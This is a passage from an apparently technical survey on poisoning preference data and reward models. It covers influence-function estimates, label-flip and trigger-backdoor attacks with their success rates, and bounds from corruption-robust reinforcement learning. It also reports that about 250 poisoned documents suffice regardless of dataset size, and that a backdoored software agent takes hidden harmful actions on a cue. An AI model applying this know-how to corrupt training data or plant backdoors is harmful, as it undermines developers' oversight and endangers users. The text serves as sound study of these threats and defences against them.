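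To make the calculation feasible, Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 and used an approximation called DataInf. It computes an inverse for each comparison separately and averages the results, instead of inverting the Hessian of the whole dataset. The order matters for rare situations. Suppose each feature varies only in its own comparisons, which make up a share $s$ of the dataset and have gradients of squared length $a$. With the loss averaged over the dataset and a small constant $\lambda$ added, the inverse curvature along the feature is

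$$\frac{1}{\lambda + s a} \qquad \text{but DataInf gives} \qquad \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1 - \frac{s a}{\lambda + a}\right)$$

If one feature accounts for 10% of the comparisons and another for 0.025%, the ratio between their true inverses approaches 400 as $\lambda$ shrinks, but the ratio between their DataInf values never exceeds 1.11. This is only an illustration, because gradients in a real network overlap, but it suggests that the approximation can hide most of the magnification that the scarcity claim predicts, even when it works well for other purposes. Min and colleagues did not sort their comparisons by rarity, and the preferences they planted, for length and for flattery, were common throughout the data.

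Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, simplified further by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes that the data constrain every direction in parameter space equally. The score is then the overlap between a comparison's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set. To find out which comparisons are worth training on, they trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 comparisons, ranked the comparisons by their estimated benefit to 3,000 validation comparisons, and continued training on the bottom, middle or top third.

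The bottom third made the models worse at predicting preferences in a separate test set. The top third first lowered the test loss and then raised it, while the average margin kept growing. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, in which large gains on a few comparisons hid losses on many others. Only the middle third steadily improved both measures. They concluded that ordinary influence scores overrate the comparisons that best match the validation set, and proposed a "truncated influence function" that keeps only comparisons with scores in a middle range. When they used DPO to train Pythia-410M, a small model, on the selected comparisons, it won 85% of matchups against the same model before preference training, compared with 75% when trained on the full dataset.

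For larger models, Zhang and colleagues replaced the truncated score with a substitute that took less compute. The comparisons it selected overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. A comparison's value therefore depends partly on the model, and an attacker could not work it out from a count of topics. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure rarity either, and the identity matrix removes the term that would magnify rare comparisons. Their score for a comparison about an unusual topic would tend to be close to zero because few validation comparisons resemble it.

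Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, kept the curvature term in their influence estimates, approximating the inverse Hessian with an iterative method. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, updating only 1.2 million parameters. Removing the 10% of comparisons scored as most harmful raised test accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

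Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also repeated the ranking with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. The two rankings largely agreed about the most harmful comparisons but agreed little more than chance about the most helpful ones. Removing the 30% of comparisons that the identity version rated most helpful reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while removing the 30% that the Hessian version rated most helpful reduced it only to about 56%.

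They speculate that helpful comparisons give the model new information about contexts in which it has learned little, where the loss is relatively flat. This is close to the claim about scarcity, but they did not test it by counting similar comparisons. It also seems at odds with their result. If the most helpful comparisons lay in flat directions, the inverse Hessian should have magnified them and made them easier to find, but it made them harder to find. This may be because it also magnifies estimation errors in those directions.

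### Attacks that choose their comparisons

If some comparisons carry much more weight than others, an attacker who can identify them should need to corrupt fewer. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can only flip labels and wants the reward model to rate a target response above or below others. They compared two ways of choosing the flips. In the first, the attacker estimates how each flip would change the target's score, using an inverse Hessian as in the derivation above. In the second, the attacker chooses flips by similarity to the target. To promote the target, for example, the attacker flips the comparisons in which the most similar responses lost.

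The largest experiment by Wu and colleagues used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and trained on 30,000 comparisons about harmlessness. The inverse Hessian required too much computation for this experiment, but choosing which comparisons to corrupt by similarity was enough. The target was the response that the uncorrupted reward model scored lowest. After Wu and colleagues flipped 0.3% of the labels, roughly 90 comparisons, the target scored at least as high as practically every other response. They also trained a policy on a corrupted reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target. With 1% of the labels flipped, the policy chose the target response to its prompt 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% before the attack.

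Wu and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to repetition in the dataset. The dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons contain something nearly identical to the target, and flipping any of them helps the attack. An attacker who can only flip labels would have fewer such comparisons to flip in a rarely sampled situation, although each one might have more influence. The experiment does not show which effect is larger, because Wu and colleagues did not compare targets that had many similar comparisons with targets that had few.

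Neither method was best in every setting. Selecting labels with the inverse Hessian worked better in simulated robot control, where flipping 10% of the labels gave success rates between about 50% and 90%. The two methods were about equal in Atari games. In a product recommendation task, selecting by similarity worked better against a neural network and reached 100% success with 5% of the labels flipped, while attacks on a linear reward model needed 10% to reach the same rate. These experiments mainly compare the two methods with each other, not with random flips, so they do not show how many fewer flips either method needs than random selection.

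Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, did include random selection. They planted a backdoor in models trained with DPO on the same harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. To corrupt a comparison, they added a trigger to the end of the prompt and reversed the label. They chose comparisons either at random or by the implicit reward margin between the two responses, computed from a policy trained on clean data. A high margin means that the clean policy strongly agrees with the original label.

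After five epochs of training Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's responses to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Share of comparisons corrupted | Approximate number | Chosen at random | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 213 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 213 selected comparisons did as much damage as 1,700 random ones, although selection made no difference when there were only 43. The random results also vary considerably, with 5% corruption producing a lower rating than 4%. Selection also helped without a trigger, but the attack needed far more data. Corrupting a selected 25% had about the same effect as corrupting a random 50%. Rando and Tramèr, who trained with RLHF, found no such benefit from selecting comparisons with a large difference in reward.

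This is good evidence that some comparisons have much more influence than others, but it doesn't show that the influential ones are rare. The score leaves out the Hessian, so it ignores how tightly the rest of the data constrain each parameter direction. In a linear model, a large margin $\theta \cdot d$ often means that the two responses differ a lot in features the model weights heavily, and reversing such a comparison pushes the parameters harder. The selection may therefore have worked only because of this stronger push.

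Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried selecting the comparisons whose gradients pointed most strongly in the dataset's average gradient direction. This did better than random selection but worse than selecting by the score. Spreading the selected comparisons evenly across clusters of similar prompts brought no improvement. Neither test compared well-covered topics with poorly covered ones. The highest-scoring comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an attacker who cannot access the target model may struggle to choose comparisons well.

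### Where the estimates break down

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers often stop training before it converges, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the inverse either does not exist or gives misleading answers. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction.

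Damping limits how much $H^{-1}$ can magnify anything, so it has its greatest effect on rarely sampled regions. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias added 0.01 to a Hessian averaged over comparisons. In the two-feature example, which has 10,025 comparisons, that would be equivalent to raising the ridge penalty from 1 to about 101. The estimated influence of a rare flip would fall from 345 times that of a common one to 24 times, even though the data and the trained model were the same. An estimate of how much scarcity matters could therefore depend largely on a constant that the researcher chose for numerical stability.

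There is also the question of whether the effects of several examples add up. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested this in logistic regression, which is the same calculation as fitting a linear reward model. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect, especially when there were few examples relative to the number of features and the penalty was weak. The formula keeps the old Hessian, which still includes the curvature that the removed examples supplied. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by multiplying each example's influence by $1/(1-h)$, where

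$$h = \sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\, d^{\top} H^{-1} d$$

is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies itself. In the two-feature example, $h$ is 0.0001 for a common comparison and 0.034 for a rare one. The correction is small in both cases, but it grows as a comparison becomes more isolated.

When an attacker adds or flips comparisons, influence functions err in the opposite direction and overestimate the effect. If an attacker injects one comparison into an empty region with a ridge penalty of 1, the influence function predicts a margin of 0.5, but the fitted margin is only 0.4 because the new comparison adds curvature. Flips also change the curvature, by moving the margin. In the region of 40 comparisons where 90% of the labels favour refusal, with no penalty, the influence function predicts that each flip lowers the margin by 0.28,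 so 17 flips should lower it by 4.7. The actual drop is 2.3, because the curvature rises as the margin approaches zero. In a purely local model, then, influence functions describe the first flip in a thin region fairly well but overestimate how easily an attacker can keep moving the margin.

In neural networks, examples can also substitute for one another. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) points out that removing one example from a cluster might change little while removing the whole cluster changes a lot. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes an image classifier trained with 20 poisoned examples, only two of which ranked among the 190 with the highest influence. When the researchers retrained the model without individual examples to measure the true effect of each, many of the poisoned ones mattered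 hardly more than clean ones. Even a perfect estimate of one comparison's weight could therefore fail to reveal an attack that relies on several.

Tests on language models have given mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught it. Among the ten training sentences with the highest influence, up to 86% contained the target for one construction, but only up to 30% did for another and up to 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. The identity matrix was consistently the weakest of the three approximations tested. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), standard influence functions failed to identify poisoned examples in deep networks.

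Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, came closest to varying scarcity. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones, for harmful shares of 50%, 25% and 8%. They checked how often the training example with the highest estimated influence on a harmful response was one of the 20. With DataInf, the method that Min and colleagues adapted, this accuracy fell from 92.5% to 52.5% to 7.3% as the harmful share fell. When the identity matrix replaced the Hessian, it fell from 95% to 0.1%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples was about 97% accurate at all three shares.

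Dilution hardly changed the model's behaviour. It complied with 91% of harmful test prompts after fine-tuning on harmful examples alone, and with 90% when 230 harmless examples were mixed in. The influence estimates did not reflect this. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the approximated inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and changes in parameters that need not produce matching changes in behaviour. The added examples were ordinary instructions that did not contradict the harmful ones, and this was imitation training, not preference training. But the result is what we would expect from the counting argument for a fixed number of corrupted examples in a growing dataset of irrelevant ones.

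## When clean data on other topics protect a thin region

In a purely local model, 17 flipped labels reverse the preference for refusal in a region of 40 comparisons about one rare poison, whatever the data on other topics. But a real reward model may be unable to stop favouring refusal there unless it also stops favouring it for other dangerous requests, and clean comparisons about those requests then make the change harder. In that case, the number of clean comparisons on a topic may be a poor guide to how many corrupted ones an attacker needs.

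### How similarity to other topics raises the number of flips

Suppose the margin of refusal over answering is $w$ for dangerous requests in general and $w+sv$ for requests about the rare poison. The weight $w$ is shared, the weight $v$ affects only the poison, and $s$ measures how differently the model represents the poison from other dangerous substances. 90% of the labels in the 20,000 clean comparisons favour refusal, which holds $w$ at about 2.2. An attacker must push $v$ to $-2.2/s$ to bring the poison's margin to zero without moving $w$.

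A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ pulls $v$ back with a force of $2.2\lambda/s$. Each flip beyond the threshold from the counting argument pushes against it with a force of $s$. The attacker therefore needs about

$$\Big(p-\tfrac12\Big)n+\frac{2.2\,\lambda}{s^2}$$

flips to reach a tie. The second term comes from similarity to other topics and does not depend on $n$. With $\lambda=1$, the numbers needed to overturn the majority are as follows.

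| Difference from other dangerous requests ($s$) | Flips, 40 clean comparisons | Injections, 40 clean comparisons | Injections, no clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 37 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.1 | impossible | about 450 | about 420 |

In the last row, even reversing all 36 labels that favor refusal is not enough. Without the 40 clean comparisons, the attacker would still need about 420 of the 450 injections, so the number of clean comparisons on the topic hardly matters.

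As in the earlier two-feature example, this protection disappears without the penalty. Few developers use a strong explicit penalty when they train a reward model, but stopping after one pass over the data also limits how far the parameters can move. The protection also shrinks if the model represents the poisoned comparisons differently from the clean data. A trigger word helps the attacker by giving the corrupted comparisons a feature of their own. Larger models may also draw finer distinctions, and Gupta and colleagues found them more vulnerable to attacks on subgroups.

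### Group size and the cost of an attack

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether the size of a group predicts how hard it is to corrupt. They trained linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker added training examples, with any features and either label, until the classifier misclassified at least half of the target group. They recorded the smallest number of added examples that worked, as a share of the clean training set.

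They ran these attacks on 1,430 synthetic two-feature datasets that differed in how far apart the two classes were and how many labels were random. They excluded groups that the clean classifier already got mostly wrong, which left 12,317 targets. They also attacked a classifier that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. This dataset, Adult, had 15,682 training examples and gave 2,736 targets, each defined by up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex.

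In both cases, neither the size of a group nor the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on it correlated strongly with the number of injections. The only measure that did was the extra loss, over the whole clean dataset, of a model that gets the group wrong. When that extra loss is small, a model can change its predictions for the group and leave the rest nearly unchanged, but when it is large, the change also causes errors on other people's records, and training on those records counteracts the change.

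The attack needed very different amounts of poisoned data for two groups of women in clerical jobs who differed only in the census entry for relationship status. The groups were similar in size, and the clean classifier got both entirely right. The attack needed injections equal to 7% of the training set (about 1,100 examples) for the women listed as "not in family", but only 2% (about 310) for those listed as "unmarried".

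Neighbours with the opposite label explain part of the variation. The target groups contained only low earners, but some high earners had the same attributes. Among groups of similar size that the classifier got entirely right, the attack tended to need fewer poisoned records where there were more of these high earners, whose records already pushed the model towards the attacker's answer. But the number needed varied widely even among groups with similar shares of high earners, so no simple description of a group was enough to predict it.

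For preference data, we can derive a direct link between extra loss and the number of flips. Reversing a label changes that comparison's loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$. Let $L$ be the clean loss, $\hat\theta$ the clean model and $\theta^\dagger$ the model the attacker wants. Training on the corrupted data can favour $\theta^\dagger$ over $\hat\theta$ only if the flips make up for its extra loss on the clean data:

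$$L(\theta^\dagger)-L(\hat\theta)\;\le\;\sum_{i\ \text{flipped}}\big[m_i(\hat\theta)-m_i(\theta^\dagger)\big]$$

The attacker therefore needs at least as many flips as the extra loss divided by the largest fall in any flipped comparison's margin. This also holds for neural networks, as long as training ends with a lower loss on the corrupted data than the clean model has. The minimum is loose, though. In the separate region of 40, a tie adds 14.7 to the loss and each margin falls by 2.2, so the minimum is 7 flips, but the attacker actually needs 16.

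The correlations support only cautious conclusions. Rose and colleagues pooled synthetic datasets of very different difficulty, which could have hidden an effect of size, although the single census dataset showed none either. Their attack steers training towards a chosen model and is more efficient when that model has a low clean loss, so some correlation with extra loss was to be expected. For one group, the attack needed 87 injections with a well-chosen model and 647 with a poorly chosen one. A better attack might also need fewer injections than they found.

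The larger limitation is that a linear classifier has a flat boundary. It often cannot isolate a small group without moving the boundary through other people's records, whereas a neural network may be able to bend its boundary around the group. In the neural networks that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, poisoning groups in proportion to their size did about the same damage to large and small groups, which fits the counting argument better. Results from linear models can therefore show that a group's size is not enough to predict its vulnerability when parameters are shared, but how strongly one topic protects another in a reward model depends on the features the network has learned.

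### How hard the clean data push back

The gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target, $g^\dagger$, also measures this resistance. In log-linear DPO, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. The 2 appears because Yang and colleagues limit each response's feature vector to length at most 1, so the vectors for two responses can differ by at most 2.

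A clean comparison on any topic adds to $g^\dagger$ if the target policy predicts its label badly. The flips have to cancel the total, or training will move the policy away from the target.

In the example with a shared weight, the difficulty of the attack depends more on the attacker's target policy than on the topic. If the target policy changes only $v$, the penalty and the 40 comparisons about the poison counteract the attack. Bringing $w$ to zero takes about 8,000 flips, because all 20,040 comparisons counteract that change. The bound from Nika and colleagues counts every clean comparison as an obstacle, so it is more realistic when the attacker can change the region only through a widely shared feature.

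An attacker who accepts an approximate result needs somewhat fewer flips. Yang and colleagues account for this by subtracting the tolerated remainder from $\|g^\dagger\|$ before dividing by $2\beta$. But a small remainder guarantees a policy near the target only if the loss curves steeply enough. Where few comparisons vary and the penalty is weak, the policy may settle far from the target.

A small gradient does not guarantee that an attack exists, either. The attacker can combine only the shifts that the existing comparisons supply, and these may point in the wrong directions. Yang and colleagues proved that no set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

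$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the length of the largest shift from one flip, and $\mu$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the two most nearly parallel shifts align. If all the shifts are at right angles to each other, 100 flips add up to at most $10B$, but if they are parallel they can add up to $100B$. A dense topic may therefore give an attacker who can only flip labels more comparisons whose shifts point the same way, even though it also contains more clean data to overcome. The condition is a weak safety guarantee for a dataset with many near-duplicates, since a single parallel pair raises $\mu$ to 1.

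For neural networks, flipping a preference label has no fixed effect on the gradient. Yang and colleagues can still state the condition for training to stop at a target, but they cannot guarantee that training will reach it.

### What theory requires of coverage

The results so far concern ordinary training, but theorists have also asked what any method could guarantee against an attacker. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that chooses a policy from a fixed set of $N$ records of situations, actions and numerical rewards. Under their $\varepsilon$-corruption model, the attacker inspects all the records and can replace up to $\varepsilon N$ of them with any others, and the learner does not know which ones were replaced.

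They proved that if rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features and each episode has $H$ steps, no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order $dH\varepsilon$ relative to the best policy. In the case used for the proof, each of $d$ combinations of situation and action has its own feature, so records of one combination don't help estimate another. At least one combination receives no more than $1/d$ of the records. The attacker puts all the corrupted records there, which raises the share of corrupted records for that combination to $d\varepsilon$ and can shift its average recorded reward by the same amount. If the reward of some other action lies midway between the true average and the recorded one, the learner cannot tell which action is better.

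More data in the same proportions would not help. Choosing the proportions in advance would not remove the problem either, because some combination always has the fewest records. With 1,000 combinations, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data can replace every record of the rarest one. This follows from the ratio $\varepsilon/q$ in the counting argument, with $q=1/d$.

But $d$ counts features and not topics. If rewards across 1,000 topics depend on ten features, and the data cover all ten evenly, concentrating the attack multiplies the contamination by about ten instead of 1,000. Theorists measure this with the feature covariance matrix

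$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,\phi^{\top}\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features for one record. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\xi$, is the average squared size of the features in the direction that the data cover least. A topic with few records does not lower $\xi$ if its features also appear in other topics.

When $\xi$ is positive, a robust algorithm can limit the loss from corruption to an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/\xi$. Zhang and colleagues note that this guarantee is no longer useful once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\xi$, because the attacker could then corrupt all the data in the least covered direction.

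If the data cover only what a good policy would do, the guaranteed limit grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. At a corruption rate of 0.01%, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 1%, which is 100 times as large, before any constants. The algorithm also has to know $\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose 1% of the records concern action A and all show a reward of 1, while action B averages 0.5. Either A is excellent, or it always fails and an attacker who controls 1% of the data has rewritten every record of it. A learner could find out which by trying A again. If it can't, and it does well on clean data, it has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 in the second case.

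*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to preference comparisons. Coverage of the reward now depends on the covariance matrix of feature differences. The paper's main algorithm fits the reward to the share $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that it fits best, then looks for a policy that is safe under the remaining uncertainty. With full coverage, the loss grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, if coverage is at least several times as large as $\varepsilon$. Under a weaker condition, the upper bound on the loss grows with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. Another algorithm, under a different condition, gives a bound that grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

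These weaker guarantees do not prove that poorly covered data are easier to attack. A limit may be high only because nobody has found a better algorithm or proof, and Zhang and colleagues say this may be true of their $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The evidence that an attacker gains from concentrating on the least covered direction comes from the lower bound and the example with two actions. The guarantees also apply only to linear models and require algorithms designed to resist corruption, a protection that ordinary reward-model training lacks. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* explains that going beyond linear rewards would require robust ways of fitting preferences that are not yet in the literature.

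### When corruption spreads to other topics

Shared features can also spread a corrupted preference to topics that nobody corrupted. When narrow harmful training makes a language model misbehave more broadly, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for this effect in two open reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose developers had trained them on 26 million comparisons. Puri and Prakash trained each model further on 1,000 comparisons about either medicine or personal finance, with no clean comparisons mixed in. Every comparison marked plausible but harmful advice as better than sound advice.

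They then tested the reward models on 799 pairs of responses about eight kinds of advice, written by a different language model than the training pairs. Before the extra training, neither reward model ever scored the harmful response higher. After training on medicine, the Llama model scored it higher in 86% of pairs from the seven other domains, and after training on finance, in 97%. For the Qwen model, the figures were about 90% and 95%. After medical training, the Llama model scored the harmful response higher in every home safety pair but in only 55% of relationship pairs.

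The preference spread less to eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The Llama model preferred the harmful response in 17% of pairs on these questions after medical training and 37% after financial training. The Qwen model did so in 24% and 51%. Accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell by 7 to 12 percentage points but stayed above 80%. The models seem to have learned to prefer a certain kind of bad advice, not harm in general.

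To separate the effect of harmful labels from that of narrow training, Puri and Prakash trained a control on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both responses were sound and the politer one won. The Llama control preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of the test pairs. Its average margin in favour of sound advice fell from 37 to 3, while training on harmful labels produced an average margin of about 3 in favour of harmful advice. Most of the lost margin therefore came from narrow training itself, and the small further change from harmful labels was enough to reverse the preference. After 10 of the 63 training steps on harmful labels, or about 160 comparisons, the Llama model still preferred sound advice in more than 90% of pairs.

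Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same data. They trained one version to imitate the harmful responses and the other with DPO on the full comparisons. The table gives the share of all test pairs in which each model favoured the harmful response.

| Model | Llama, medical | Llama, financial | Qwen, medical | Qwen, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
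| Reward model | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Language model, DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Language model, imitation | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Language model before this training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The reward models changed much more, although the two measures are not equivalent, because a reward model scores a response directly, while for a language model the researchers compared the average probability it gave to the words of each response. When the language models wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, between 1.2% and 8% of answers were misaligned after imitation, and none of 800 were after DPO. The researchers did not train a policy on any of the corrupted reward models.

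This result is consistent with the idea that other topics provide protection, because the 26 million earlier comparisons were no longer part of the training. They had given the reward model large initial margins, but they could not counteract the new training as it shrank those margins. If the developers had trained on harmful medical comparisons alongside clean ones about law and careers, a model that preferred bad advice in general would have ranked the clean ones incorrectly. To fit both sets, it would have had to learn a preference confined to medicine.

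Misalignment confined to one domain may be harder to learn. Puri and Prakash cite work on language models by Soligo and colleagues, who found that such narrow misalignment exists but that the general version fits the harmful data better for the same size of parameter change. This resembles the shared-weight example, where changing $v$ alone takes a larger move than changing $w$. Puri and Prakash used only harmful comparisons, so their experiment does not show how many clean comparisons from other domains would confine the corruption to medicine, or whether enough of them would prevent it there too.

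## Why too few corrupted examples fail even where nothing contradicts them

The calculations so far count the clean data that an attacker must outweigh. In a region with none, a purely local reward model would follow a single injected comparison. Real networks usually do not, because they can fit a handful of examples without changing how they treat new cases. The attacker therefore still needs enough corrupted examples for training to produce a general rule.

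### Memorising cases and learning a rule

Suppose an attacker injects comparisons about one rare poison, each ranking an answer above a refusal. They all mention the poison, but each is worded differently. In the earlier linear examples, every comparison about the poison had the same features, so whatever the model learned from one applied to all. A neural network can instead tie the wrong preference to each comparison's particular wording, which new requests will not repeat.

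We can add this to the linear model. Let each of $k$ injected comparisons have a shared feature of length $s$ and a private feature of length $u$ that no other comparison has. Suppose training finds the smallest parameters that give all $k$ comparisons a margin of $M$. A new comparison has the shared feature and none of the private ones, and its margin is

$$M\,\frac{k}{k+\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{u^2}{s^2}$$

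Fitting the comparisons through their private features takes a separate parameter for each one, while a single parameter on the shared feature serves all of them, so the model relies more on the shared feature as $k$ grows. If $\rho$ is 100, one comparison moves the margin on new requests by 1% of $M$. Ten comparisons move it by 9%, 100 by 50%, and 250 by 71%. The model fits its training comparisons perfectly in every case, and the calculation includes no clean comparisons.

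Something similar happens in real preference training. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two language models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The models favoured the attacker's response in 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training, and in 98.7% and 99.6% afterwards. Yet the attack had only limited success on new prompts. Memorisation may be only part of the reason. DPO rewards a model for making one response more probable relative to another, and the paper suggests that this can leave the preferred response too improbable for the model to write.

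### A trigger is an empty region that the attacker creates

To find out how many corrupted examples it takes to teach a model a rule, researchers need a situation in which no clean data contradict the rule. A backdoor provides one because the attacker adds a trigger that no clean example contains.

The network must also have enough capacity to learn the extra rule. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can memorise on top of a correct classifier. It proves that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for the triggered inputs, and that none can succeed if it is zero. Large language models have much spare capacity, so this condition offers little protection. The theorems do not establish how many examples training needs to find the attack.

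Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, studied preference data in which the trigger is an angry tone instead of a fixed phrase, so the backdoor has to work on angry messages that were absent from training. For a fixed number of corrupted comparisons, an attacker who uses more varied messages can cover more of what users might write, but each message appears less often and has less influence on the model.

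### 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset

The largest experiments on this question concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

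Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded with 250 documents at every model size and with every amount of clean data, and the final increase exceeded 200, but it failed in every case with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the poisoning rate had determined success, the largest model should have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest. The backdoor also appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents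 in models of different sizes, although the larger models had by then trained on far more clean text.

In a smaller set of runs, the researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put many of them in the same batch, the group of examples used for one parameter update. They suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, and a batch with many poisoned examples uses them all for just one.

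That would also explain why the minimum varies with the training method. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples to make the same switch to German. When they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour under one kind of training. Even there, the minimum could be lower, because the researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250.

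### What the fine-tuning experiments held constant

In an experiment closer to the subject of preference data, Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most dangerous requests. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with a trigger and harmful answers. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack required.

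The researchers fitted formulas to these results. For the Llama experiments, the success rate came to about

$$0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit equally well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the near absence of growth is plain in the measurements too. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the backdoor that switched to German passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

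However, the number of harmful questions with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A dataset of 100,000 with 100 poisoned examples contained 100 refusals and 99,800 ordinary instructions. When the researchers enlarged the dataset, they added only ordinary instructions, which have no bearing on how to treat a harmful request. The experiments therefore show that unrelated clean data do not dilute the attack. They do not show whether a scarcity of relevant clean data, as in thin regions, helps an attacker, because the ratio of relevant clean data to poison never changed. For example, 100 poisoned examples might not be enough among 10,000 refusals, and fewer might be enough among only ten refusals.

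Even the finding about unrelated data depends on the order of training. When Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples and refusals after all the ordinary instructions, 20 poisoned examples were too few, and the attack needed more of them after 10,000 instructions than after 1,000. They have no good explanation for why fine-tuning on harmless examples first made the backdoor harder to learn.

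In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of relevant clean data separately. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out software tasks and to take a hidden harmful action as well when a particular cue was present. The clean examples came from the same set of conversations but contained neither the cue nor the harmful action. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even where they made up 49% of the data, while success was common from about 1,000 upwards.

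This is better evidence of a true minimum, because even the most favourable mixture could not make up for too few examples. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, and none of it contained the cue, so again nothing directly contradicted the backdoor. Chance had a large effect near the boundary. Four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost the same final training loss had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

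All these experiments trained models to imitate text. Nobody has yet run equivalent experiments on preference comparisons, varying the numbers of corrupted, relevant and unrelated examples separately.

### Small groups that resisted a corrupted majority

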